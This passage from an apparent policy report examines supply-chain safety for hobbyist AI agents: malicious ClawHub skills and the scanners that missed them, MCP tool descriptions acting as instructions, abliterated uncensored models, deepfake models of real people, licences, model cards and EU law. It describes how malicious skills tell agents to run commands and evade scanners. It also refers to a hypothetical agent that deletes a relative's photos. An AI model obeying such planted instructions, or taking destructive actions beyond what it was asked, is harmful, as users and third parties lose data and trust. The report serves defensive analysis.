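ClawHub was slow to act at first. OpenSourceMalware contacted its administrators and Steinberger several times before Steinberger replied, and when he did, most of the skills were still available in the GitHub copy. ClawHub added a feature for reporting bad skills on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. Crypto News Navigator's *OpenClaw's ClawHub Flags 1184 Malicious Skills Targeting Crypto Wallets* reports that ClawHub also began hiding skills after several reports and removed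 more than 2,400 suspicious packages.

Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, would scan every skill. A language model also summarises what each skill does. ClawHub uses this analysis to automatically approve skills that appear harmless, put warnings on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw warned users in the announcement that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe and that malicious instructions in plain language would not match any virus signature.

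Attackers adapted within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* identified 40 skills that passed scans because they sent users to another website for the malware. It concluded that ClawHub could do little about malware hosted elsewhere. That seems too generous to ClawHub, since all 40 skills told users to download the same unfamiliar program, and ClawHub could have held any skill with that instruction for human review.

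Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One included a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files. JFrog, another security company, had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. A second skill used the same kind of fake requirement as the February campaign and had passed ClawHub's automated audit. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

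The tests by Yang and colleagues help explain these misses. ClawHub uses the first three detectors in this table, though it may run them with different language models than the researchers did. No marketplace in the study uses the fourth.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
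| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The 7.4 per cent is the rate for only one layer of ClawHub's checks. Malicious skills are now rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. If 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills were malicious, the fourth detector would catch 93 of them but also flag about 624 harmless ones, so only about one warning in eight would be right. The tests may exaggerate the error rate, because some of the harmless skills were chosen from suspicious-looking cases. But in the public ClawHub audit reports that the researchers collected, SkillSpector had advised against installing 45.8 per cent of the skills.

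Combining scanners does not produce a clear answer either. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and SkillSpector. Of the skills that were flagged at all, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one of the three. VirusTotal flagged 73 per cent of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7 per cent. VirusTotal searches for known malware, while SkillSpector checks what a skill would allow an agent to do.

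ClawHub labelled 37.8 per cent of all skills "suspicious", which according to Koc and colleagues means users should review them before trusting them. One, a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, could receive commands in ways its description did not properly disclose. The label was reasonable, but people who see it on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore it, much as they do with approval requests.

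The best evidence that removal works comes from Zhao and colleagues, who searched again on 15 July for the 627 malicious skills they had identified. Only 23 were still identifiable on ClawHub, all labelled "malicious" or "suspicious". So ClawHub removes most skills that researchers have exposed, but this is little evidence of how quickly it finds new ones.

Removing a skill from a marketplace also leaves installed copies in place. According to Unit 42, some of the early skills scheduled commands that kept running after the user deleted the skill. OpenSourceMalware warned that people were still copying removed skills from the GitHub archive for their own use.

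### Other marketplaces and plugin stores

ClawHub now does more checking than some of its rivals. Yang and colleagues found three outside scanners on skills.sh, and two outside scanners plus the site's own rules on SkillMD. SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner, although SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files. Meller points out that many agents accept the same skill format. An author whom ClawHub bans can therefore offer the same skill on another marketplace, and no single marketplace can remove it from all the others.

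Some registries instead list servers, which are add-on programs that connect models to outside tools and data using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP can require a user's consent before an agent uses a tool. According to Meller, a skill can bypass MCP by telling the agent to run a command directly, so the belief that MCP makes skills safe is a dangerous misconception.

MCP servers pose their own vetting problems. A server gives the agent a description of each tool, which the agent may treat as an instruction. Koc and colleagues cite research on "rug pulls", in which a server's operator changes a tool after users have accepted it. A registry that reviewed servers only when it listed them would miss such a change, and delisting the server later would not disconnect the agents already using it.

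Large companies have also struggled with vetting. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which Koc and colleagues also cite, found that review was weak and that developers could change how a skill worked after Amazon had approved it. Another evaluation raised privacy and safety concerns about OpenAI's former plugins for ChatGPT. Unlike ClawHub, these companies can cut off an add-on for every user at once, because their own servers pass each request to it.

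### Host or distributor

If a marketplace is only a host, responsibility for a bad skill lies mainly with its author and the person who chose to install it. This view is reasonable because ClawHub does not write the skills, and Koi thought manual review could no longer keep up once a marketplace had passed 2,000 of them. ClawHub also cannot know what else an assembler has installed or what the agent is allowed to do, which may determine whether a skill is dangerous. Consistent with this view, OpenClaw advises users to check a skill's permissions and start with publishers they trust.

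Meller takes the opposite view and tells anyone who runs a skill registry, "You are operating an app store. Assume it will be abused." A site that ranks skills, features some on its front page and makes them easy to install influences what people run on their computers. ClawHub also judges content. It blocked a browser tool that promoted ways around websites' bot detection, even though the person installing it would not have been the victim. An assembler who sees a "Pass" has some reason to think ClawHub has vouched for the skill.

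Meller's view is more convincing for the February attacks. The malicious instructions were often in plain sight, a few accounts had uploaded most of the malicious skills, and ClawHub's rankings promoted them. ClawHub could have prevented much of this without reading every skill. Meller suggests reviewing the top-ranked ones, and the most popular 5 per cent in the March snapshot came to fewer than 1,100. Meller's view is also convincing for the padded skill that stayed up for about two months after JFrog exposed it, because by then ClawHub needed only to act on public information.

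The argument is weaker when a skill causes harm that its author did not intend. ClawHub could require the photo skill's author to declare that the skill deletes files, in a permission list similar to those *ClawdPwned* proposes. But ClawHub could not know that the assembler would use the skill on an archive that a relative also used.

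## How hobbyist fine-tuners and model hubs handle safety

People who assemble their own AI systems get most of their models and skills from a few large sites. Model hubs have a harder job than sites that host skills, because nobody can vet weights by reading them and many people who upload derivative models see refusals as a fault to correct.

### From a company's release to a home computer

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, descended from which others. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but their descendants extended the family to five generations. Some families reach nearly 40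 generations. The data include only the links that uploaders recorded, so many families are probably larger than they look.

Fine-tuned models usually list one or a few languages, most often English, while the models they start from tend to support many. The fine-tuned models' descriptions are also shorter, on average about half the length of the parent model's, so someone who builds a system from a model that has been fine-tuned many times has less information to work with than someone who downloads the original.

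Several parties can be involved in making and distributing one uncensored model. After the French company Mistral released Mistral-Small-24B, Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, hired Eric Hartford to make a version that would refuse very few requests. Hartford makes a popular family of fine-tunes called Dolphin. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), other people then published 73 quantised copies of this version on Hugging Face, and 77 projects on GitHub use either this version or Venice's paid service.

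Fine-tuning and quantising are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs studied models that the community calls "uncensored" because their makers have deliberately removed the safeguards in the weights. It found that at least 1,055 accounts had made such models and at least 1,011 had quantised them to run on home computers, but only 24 per cent of the makers had done both. Most makers had published a single model, but three accounts produced 52 per cent of the quantised copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has partly automated the work. It published 2,905 uncensored copies in a little over two years, so it is unlikely that anyone tested how each one behaved.

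Hugging Face lets uploaders choose whether to use their own names, and few of these people do. Hartford and Georgi Gerganov, who created the runtime llama.cpp, are exceptions. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) took mradermacher to be one person, but those running the account describe themselves as a team. Sokhansanj could only guess tentatively who ran TheBloke, an account that supplied many popular quantised models before it became inactive.

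### How many models have had their refusals removed

Researchers have counted uncensored models in several ways. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" in models' names, tags and descriptions. The cybercrime study *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) also started with searches. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to separate original uncensored models from copies. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) gives the number of models on Hugging Face that are "abliterated", meaning their weights have been edited to suppress refusals.

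| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | Models related to uncensoring | 17,104 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that matched the search words | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Quantised copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |

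The highest figure counts search results. 10a Labs reports that the same researchers eventually identified about 11,000 models as uncensored. Sokhansanj's search could include role-playing models that still refuse dangerous requests. 10a Labs tried to exclude such models and rejected 30 per cent of its candidates, but no person checked GPT-5's judgements. All of these counts depend heavily on labels, so they tend to miss models whose makers do not advertise the changes they made.

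The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face has risen tenfold from about 600 in 2024, although part of the rise may come from makers who switched from other methods. 10a Labs links the latest growth to Heretic, a tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates abliteration. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

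The number of people who use these models is much harder to establish, because one person can download a model many times. The models Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million downloads in total, not many more than the 38.4 million of a single official model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from twenty accounts made up 86 per cent of the 43.1 million.

People seem to use whatever is easiest to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Developers began to publish these applications faster in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, as Ollama became an easy way to download and run models at home. Thirty per cent of the applications use Hartford's Dolphin models, which Ollama includes in its catalogue. 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and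 the most common kind was a general chatbot.

### The case for models that do not refuse

In his essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should decline to explain how to make a bomb, but he objects to building the same limits into every model. Many open-weight models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals as well as its tone. Hartford thinks this spread one American company's values to everyone, when Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should each be able to have their own model. He wants people to start with a model trained without those refusals and values, then add the values they choose.

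He also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a murderer's dialogue for a novel, learning out of curiosity how a weapon works, or erotic role-play, which is legal even if others disapprove of it. His bluntest argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." In return, he holds the user responsible for the output, as with a knife or a car. The group he founded, Cognitive Computations, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values.

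Weidmann makes a more political case. He told NPR that a very small number of companies now decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Some people who worry about these models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, says police could use an unrestricted model to simulate a possible attack.

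The complaint about needless refusals has some support. In Nakao and Takemoto's robot tests, a reminder to act responsibly made one medical model refuse nearly every harmless instruction. But removing refusals does not always solve the problem. When Han and Takahashi told both the abliterated Llama model and Meta's official version to refuse unsafe requests, the abliterated model accepted slightly fewer harmless ones.

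Hartford's argument from ownership is strongest when only the owner bears the consequences. In the photo archive case, the computer belonged to the person who assembled the system, but the relative also had a claim to the photos. A model that never refuses its owner's requests may also follow instructions in a stranger's email.

Leaving responsibility with users makes sense only if they know what the model is and other people can find them. The community does fairly well at informing users. Makers commonly put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name, which is a clearer warning than most derivatives carry, although a merge that contains such a model may omit the warning. Finding users is much harder because these models run on private computers and the upstream developer never sees the requests. NPR could therefore report only anecdotal evidence of misuse, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS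 chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research an attack.

### People who never agreed to take part

Hobbyists also train image models to imitate real people, usually without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub popular with makers of image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four in five of the models were adapters, which a hobbyist can train on a home computer with a small number of photos.

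The researchers also checked by hand more than 15,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found 2,081 that imitated identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that any of these people had consented. People did not have to be famous to be imitated, and one person in the "Celebrity" category had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

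For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not measure how often people used the models for pornography. But what the uploaders wrote suggests that some people did. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and one uploader wrote that the training pictures of an adult performer were explicit.

The arguments for uncensored text models do not transfer well to models trained on a particular person's face. The maker of a general model cannot know which of its countless uses a user will choose, but someone who trains a model on one woman's face has already chosen whom it will depict. Satire and some other uses may be defensible without her consent, but the maker cannot leave it entirely to downloaders to decide which uses are acceptable.

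A small group uploads many of these models. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half of them had uploaded only one, while one account had uploaded 975. Money was probably not the main motive, since all the deepfake models together had earned the equivalent of about $1,500 in Buzz, the currency Civitai's users can tip makers with.

### How deepfake developers see their responsibility

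*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven members of a project that makes face-swapping software. The project's leaders state publicly that the software is for ethical uses, and they ban people who ask for help with pornography. But they thought they could not stop anyone from using it. Their licence lets anyone run the software for any purpose, a principle the free software movement calls "Freedom 0". The leaders had chosen to keep that licence, but they spoke of it as something they had to accept.

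Some members called the software just a tool. One compared it to paint, arguing that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive picture. Many believed deepfakes would spread whatever they did, because rival programs existed. Some thought more deepfakes would do good by teaching people not to believe every video they see.

One leader had a more practical reason for not building in a pornography filter. The leader expected that someone would publish a copy without the filter, and that users would switch to it and leave the project's ethical rules behind. Another member thought a filter would stop many people, because those who want this kind of pornography care about the result and seldom know how to change the code. The popularity of models that are easy to install through Ollama suggests that this member was right about most users, though a few would always get round a filter.

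The leaders relied instead on refusing to help people with such aims. One called this the best they could do, but admitted that these people would not reveal their aims. Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He tried not to read those details and used the reports to fix the software.

Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so developers elsewhere may do less. Even this project acted partly because of outside pressure. Google had dropped it from search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said that the public ethics statement was a response to these actions. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from the project's discussion pages, and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login. The interviews did not measure whether people made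 fewer abusive videos after these changes.

### What hubs do and where the models go

Hugging Face and Civitai had different rules on depicting real people when Hawkins and colleagues compared them. Hugging Face bans content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. An uploader could therefore comply by advertising such a model with a picture of the person clothed. The table shows how many models on each site imitated real people.

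| Image generator | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the sites attract different users, and the researchers selected models differently on each. The rule did little to keep out Flux models, which first appeared in August 2024. Hugging Face lets people report models, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it mostly waits for these reports.

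Civitai was much more active against models that depict children. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material and removed another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors, but they checked only names and descriptions, so they could have missed disguised models. Still, a hub can evidently keep out most models of an unwanted kind by checking uploads instead of waiting for complaints.

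Civitai closed the loophole for adults in May 2025, when it promised to remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), this would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study. The announcement came within three weeks of the study's release as a preprint, but the study may not have caused it. Governments were also preparing laws against sexual deepfakes, and Civitai, which sells Buzz for real money, depends on payment companies that can refuse to serve sites whose content they object to. Losing payment services would hurt Civitai far more than the makers, who had earned little from their models.

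Anyone who kept a copy of a removed model can upload it elsewhere, and a hobbyist can train a replacement in an evening. The policy still makes these models harder for the merely curious to find, and it removes the rankings and tips that encouraged people to make them.

Hugging Face is more permissive with text models, and openly lists thousands that have had their refusals removed. Hosted services are more cautious, though Venice.ai is an exception. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

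Hubs can also gate a model, which means that people must log in or request access before they download it. But a gate controls only the copy behind it. Sokhansanj points out that people who upload their own versions of a gated model need not require a login.

Takedowns also have limited effect when other people have copied a model. Triangle104, an account that had published 936 quantised copies of uncensored models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that the models survive in other copies, but does not say how many. Popular models are likely to survive. One maker, huihui-ai, had published 192 uncensored models, and other people had made about 1,800 quantised copies of them, or more than nine each. Other makers' models averaged about two copies each, so many may have none, and removing a model with no copies could well end its circulation.

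An anonymous user posted the first widely available face-swapping program on a Reddit forum, and others built many open-source deepfake projects on it, including the one that Widder and colleagues studied. Reddit has since banned the forum, but the projects continue. Weidmann is making plans to keep Heretic available in case hubs restrict abliterated models.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. 10a Labs sees a narrower one in the three accounts that make half of the quantised copies, and argues that changes there would have more effect than action against individual makers. A hub could, for instance, require these accounts to pass on any warning that came with the original model. Banning the accounts would be less likely to have a lasting effect, because others could automate the same work. It would also remove many ordinary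 models, since RichardErkhov, the smallest of the three, has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them appear in the count of uncensored copies.

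## Licences, model cards and component records

When people copy a model from one site to another, they usually include its licence and its model card, the page that describes it. A component may also come with a technical record, such as a list of its parts or a digital signature. An assembler can learn something from each of these, but the people who write them mostly avoid accepting responsibility for what the component does.

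### What licences disclaim and forbid

Many open-weight models carry licences designed for ordinary software. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 223 used the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 used the MIT licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Both licences let people use, change and share a model for almost any purpose, but only if they accept it "as is". This means the supplier does not promise that the model works and, as far as the law allows, will not pay for damage it causes.

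Companies that write their own licences keep these disclaimers. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes users "solely responsible" for judging whether the model suits their purpose. They must also indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of the model. Anyone who uses any part of the model accepts these terms by doing so. If the merge in the photo archive case contained a Llama 4 model and the stranger sued Meta over the false accusation, Meta could try to recover its costs from the assembler. But the licence could not stop the stranger from suing, because the stranger never agreed to it.

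Some licences also restrict what people may do with a model. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote the OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows free sharing but forbids 13 kinds of use, including defaming people, giving medical advice, and posting machine-generated text without saying a machine wrote it. The false accusation would probably break the rule on defamation. Deleting the relative's photos would break none of the specific rules, which mostly concern misuse rather than accidents. The licence also makes users accountable for whatever they generate with the model.

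Chae and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such restrictions unless the licence itself includes them. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. The model cards do not mention the policy, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could have found only by following a link. Even restrictions inside a licence may be weak. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. A developer would also have to discover the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer.

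### How the terms disappear

Both custom licences require people to pass the terms on. Anyone who distributes a Llama derivative must include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". Under OpenRAIL-M, anyone who shares a derivative must include the original use restrictions in its licence as an "enforceable provision". *Open RAIL M Unclear*, a 2023 commentary, objects that this wording does not specify who should be able to enforce the restrictions. The commentary also notes that a fine-tuner must make them enforceable but has no duty to enforce them.

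Developers often neglect even the simplest of these duties. Meta sets similar redistribution terms for Llama 3.2, but three of the seven third-party derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B that Han and Takahashi tested have names that do not begin with "Llama", such as "CyberXP_Agent_Llama_3.2_1B". The lapse is minor because the name still identifies the model family, but it suggests that nobody checks whether developers follow the terms.

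Restrictions on how a model may be used are almost always lost at the last step, when a developer builds the model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into about 136,000 GitHub repositories. Of the repositories that used a model with a licence written specially for machine learning, only 0.4 per cent kept a licence of that kind. The paper concluded that 35.5 per cent of all links between a model and a repository broke the model's terms.

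That last figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When the researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover restrictions specific to AI, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent. Much of the code also only names a model for the user's computer to download from the hub, which may not count as distributing the model. The study is therefore stronger evidence that users rarely see the terms than that a third of developers break them.

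Permissive licences require much less, mainly that people keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences and found both items in only 3.2 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications they checked. Even when a model had both, only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used it kept its notice. Site design may explain part of the gap between models and applications, since GitHub projects by convention include a separate licence file, while uploaders to Hugging Face usually just name a licence in the model card.

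The same study found that only 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million models had a declared base model and only 7.1 per cent had declared training data. These gaps matter more for safety than missing copyright notices, because they make it harder to find where a fault came from. The licence label is not a reliable guide to a model's ancestry either. Laufer and colleagues found that as people make derivatives, licences tend to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require derivatives to keep the same terms). A merge labelled "Apache 2.0" may therefore have a parent whose maker forbade some of what the assembler wants to do.

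### Model cards and the proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues argue that current model cards are not enough to govern what happens to a model after release. Of the 500 popular models, 498 had a card, but only 376 had one with any safety-related content, and only 106 had a use policy.

Even 376 is probably too high, because the researchers counted keywords. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "capabilities" would count as covering those dangers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that the 100 cards it examined often mentioned safety evaluation and limitations but rarely described them in depth. Chae and colleagues likewise criticise warnings such as "may generate harmful content" for not specifying what was tested or how the model failed.

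Among these 500 models, popularity was unrelated to how much a card contained. The two may still be related over a wider range of popularity, since *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

Model cards for derivatives are worse. Han and Takahashi used a language model to read the cards of small-model derivatives and found safety aims or measures in only 147 of 2,688 (about 5 per cent). For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 324 of 3,353 (about 10 per cent). Some of those cards may describe the removal of safeguards, because in their own notes on the models they tested, the researchers counted a statement about removing refusals as a safety note.

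Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for each model. The card's author would list the models used to build the model, including any whose output served as training data, and explain how its makers trained it to behave safely. The author would also report how it responded to harmful requests, disguised requests and attempts to override its instructions, and list known failures and anything untested. Benchmark scores are optional, because the researchers consider a model's ancestry more informative. Anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model should update or replace the card and test again.

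For the photo archive, the most useful line in the template would be the box to tick if nobody has evaluated the model as an agent or with tools. The assembler would have known from a tick there that nobody had tested how the model behaves with access to files.

The proposal would not make anyone upstream more liable. The card is presented as information, "not a guarantee of safe use". The researchers also drafted a revised Apache licence that includes a use policy and requires makers of derivatives to state their changes in a model card. The licence still supplies the model "as is", and adds an indemnity for the licensor against some claims related to training data.

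One objection is that volunteers will not fill in such a card. The template runs to several pages, and an account such as mradermacher has published thousands of quantised copies. Survey evidence supports this objection. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face. Only 22 per cent said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models, and nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always got in the way. Full documentation may be even rarer among publishers as a whole, since only about 7 per cent of those invited took part, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer.

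Chae and colleagues reply to a broader version of this objection. They argue that compulsory disclosure has mostly failed when aimed at ordinary consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable readers. They also warn that governments may impose heavier rules if voluntary ones fail. Neither point addresses hobbyists' lack of time, and many assemblers are ordinary consumers rather than technically capable readers.

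Uploaders might fill in a much shorter card with only three questions: what the parent models were, what the uploader changed, and whether anyone tested the result. The hub could answer the first question where its own records are complete, and if nobody had tested the result, the uploader could just write "not tested". In the survey, users' preferred reforms included a compulsory card template, while publishers preferred standard names and version numbers.

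### What component lists and signatures prove

Software companies keep machine-readable lists of the components in their products, called software bills of materials. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and both now have extensions for AI models and datasets. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists for every product that contains that component. A list is accurate and complete only if the information entered in it is, and a component's presence on the list is not evidence that it is safe.

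A digital signature lets people detect changes to a file. The publisher runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can compute the hash again and check it against the signature. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the upstream developer's signature does not match a quantised copy of the model. Whoever made the copy would have to sign it themselves.

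Build provenance adds a signed statement of the inputs and process that produced a file. For a merge, it would list the parent models' hashes and the proportions used. Because merging is only arithmetic, another person could usually repeat it and compare the results. Checking a claim about fine-tuning is harder, because repeating the fine-tuning would take the original data and much more computing, and might still not give identical weights.

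| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | What its author says the system contains | That the list is complete or the parts are safe |
| Signature | Who published a file, if the key is really theirs, and that nobody has changed it since | How the model behaves, or whether its publisher is honest |
| Build provenance | Which inputs and process the builder vouches for | That the inputs were harmless |

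Component records have so far worked poorly for models because much of the underlying information is missing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 per cent had at least one important piece of metadata missing or wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 97,500 automatically generated component lists for models. The lists consistently included the fields that the CycloneDX standard requires but often omitted intended use, limitations and safety risks, so a list can meet the standard and still give an assembler little information about safety.

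In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60 per cent of publishers expected resistance to making SPDX's AI format compulsory. One publisher compared tracking every data source to "trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". In each of the two groups surveyed, fewer than a third had traced a model's origins further back than the model it was directly built from.

### A record for the photo archive system

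The assembler in the hypothetical case could write a short record like this one.

| Field | Entry | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Name, hash and level of quantisation | Assembler |
| Recipe for the merge | Parents named, proportions missing | Maker of the merge |
| Fine-tuning data | Missing for one parent | Fine-tuner |
| Original training data | Missing | Upstream developers |
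| Licence | "Apache 2.0", with one parent's terms unknown | Makers of the merge and its parents |
| Runtime and framework | Versions and permission settings | Assembler |
| Photo skill | Version and hash, but no statement on whether it deletes files | Skill author |
| Posting skill | Version and hash | Assembler |
| Persona file and memory | Hashes on the date of the record | Assembler, until the agent edits the files |
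| Tests of the whole system | None | Assembler |
| Which weights make the agent likely to delete files | Blank | **Nobody, with present methods** |
| How the agent will act in every situation it meets | Blank | **Nobody** |
| What the agent will later write in its memory | Blank | **Nobody** |

The missing entry for the photo skill matters most, because it could have prompted the assembler to make the archive read-only. The hashes would help mainly after the damage was done. If the persona file no longer matched its hash, an investigator would know that someone or something had edited it since the record was made, which Scott Shambaugh could not establish about MJ Rathbun's file. An old copy of the file would be more useful than a hash, because it would also show what had changed.

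### Lessons from ordinary software

Volunteers disclaimed liability for free software long before anyone shared models. They earn nothing from it and cannot foresee who will use it or for what, and a single lawsuit could ruin them. The work of patching fell instead to integrators, the companies that build free components into their products. These companies know how they use a component, have income from customers, and can send out updates. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets some duties for organisations that support open-source projects.)

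In December 2021, a serious flaw in Log4j became public. Log4j is a free logging library that volunteers maintained and companies had built into a huge number of products. The volunteers released a fix within days, then further versions because the first was incomplete. Many companies took far longer to install the fixes, often because they did not know they were using Log4j, which could be part of another component. In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it could take action if they failed to protect consumers' data from the flaw. The warning was for companies using Log4j, not for the volunteers. The incident strengthened the case for component lists, because a company with a good one could look up where it needed the fixes.

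A component list would not have exposed the backdoor in xz, a free compression tool used across Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its overstretched volunteer maintainer, gained the power to publish releases, and added hidden code. Tan's releases had valid signatures because Tan was an authorised publisher. Better build provenance might have helped, since the downloadable releases contained a malicious script that was absent from the public code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. A hobbyist who has published good fine-tunes for years could likewise sign a harmful one, and there would be no readable code to check for the fault.

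Log4j's users could tell from a version number whether they had the flaw. People who suspect a flaw in an upstream model mostly have to test their own copy, which Ajibode and colleagues found both publishers and users do. Tracing the copy's ancestry would not be enough to establish its condition, since later fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse.

Patching is no easier, because an upstream developer's improvements to a model do not reach existing derivatives. The fine-tuners would have to repeat their training on the new version, and other people would then have to merge and quantise the results again. Some of them will have lost interest or disappeared. Under BigScience's licence, users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model, but an assembler cannot update a merge that nobody has remade. Han and Takahashi's safety adapter comes closest to a software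 patch, but it repaired only part of the damage.

Like a company that integrates components, the assembler chooses them and knows what they are for, but has no customers to pay for maintenance and no staff to do it. The runtime, framework and skills can still receive ordinary updates, but if the fault is in the model, the assembler can usually only replace the model or limit what the agent may do.

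## Duties under the EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

A licence can limit what a supplier owes to the people who accept it, but it cannot cancel duties imposed by legislation. Two European Union laws are relevant to assembled systems: the AI Act, which regulates AI models and the systems built on them, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. Regulators enforce both laws, mainly against people who supply products. Compensation for victims depends mostly on other laws.

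### Providers, deployers and people at home

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is essentially the weights, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that the duties of model providers do not apply to someone who merely builds a system around a model. (Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar at European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg studies operations management at Oxford.)

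| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, plus risk assessment for the most capable models |
| System provider | Whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name | Making clear that people are dealing with an AI and marking generated content, plus extensive testing and documentation if the system is high-risk |
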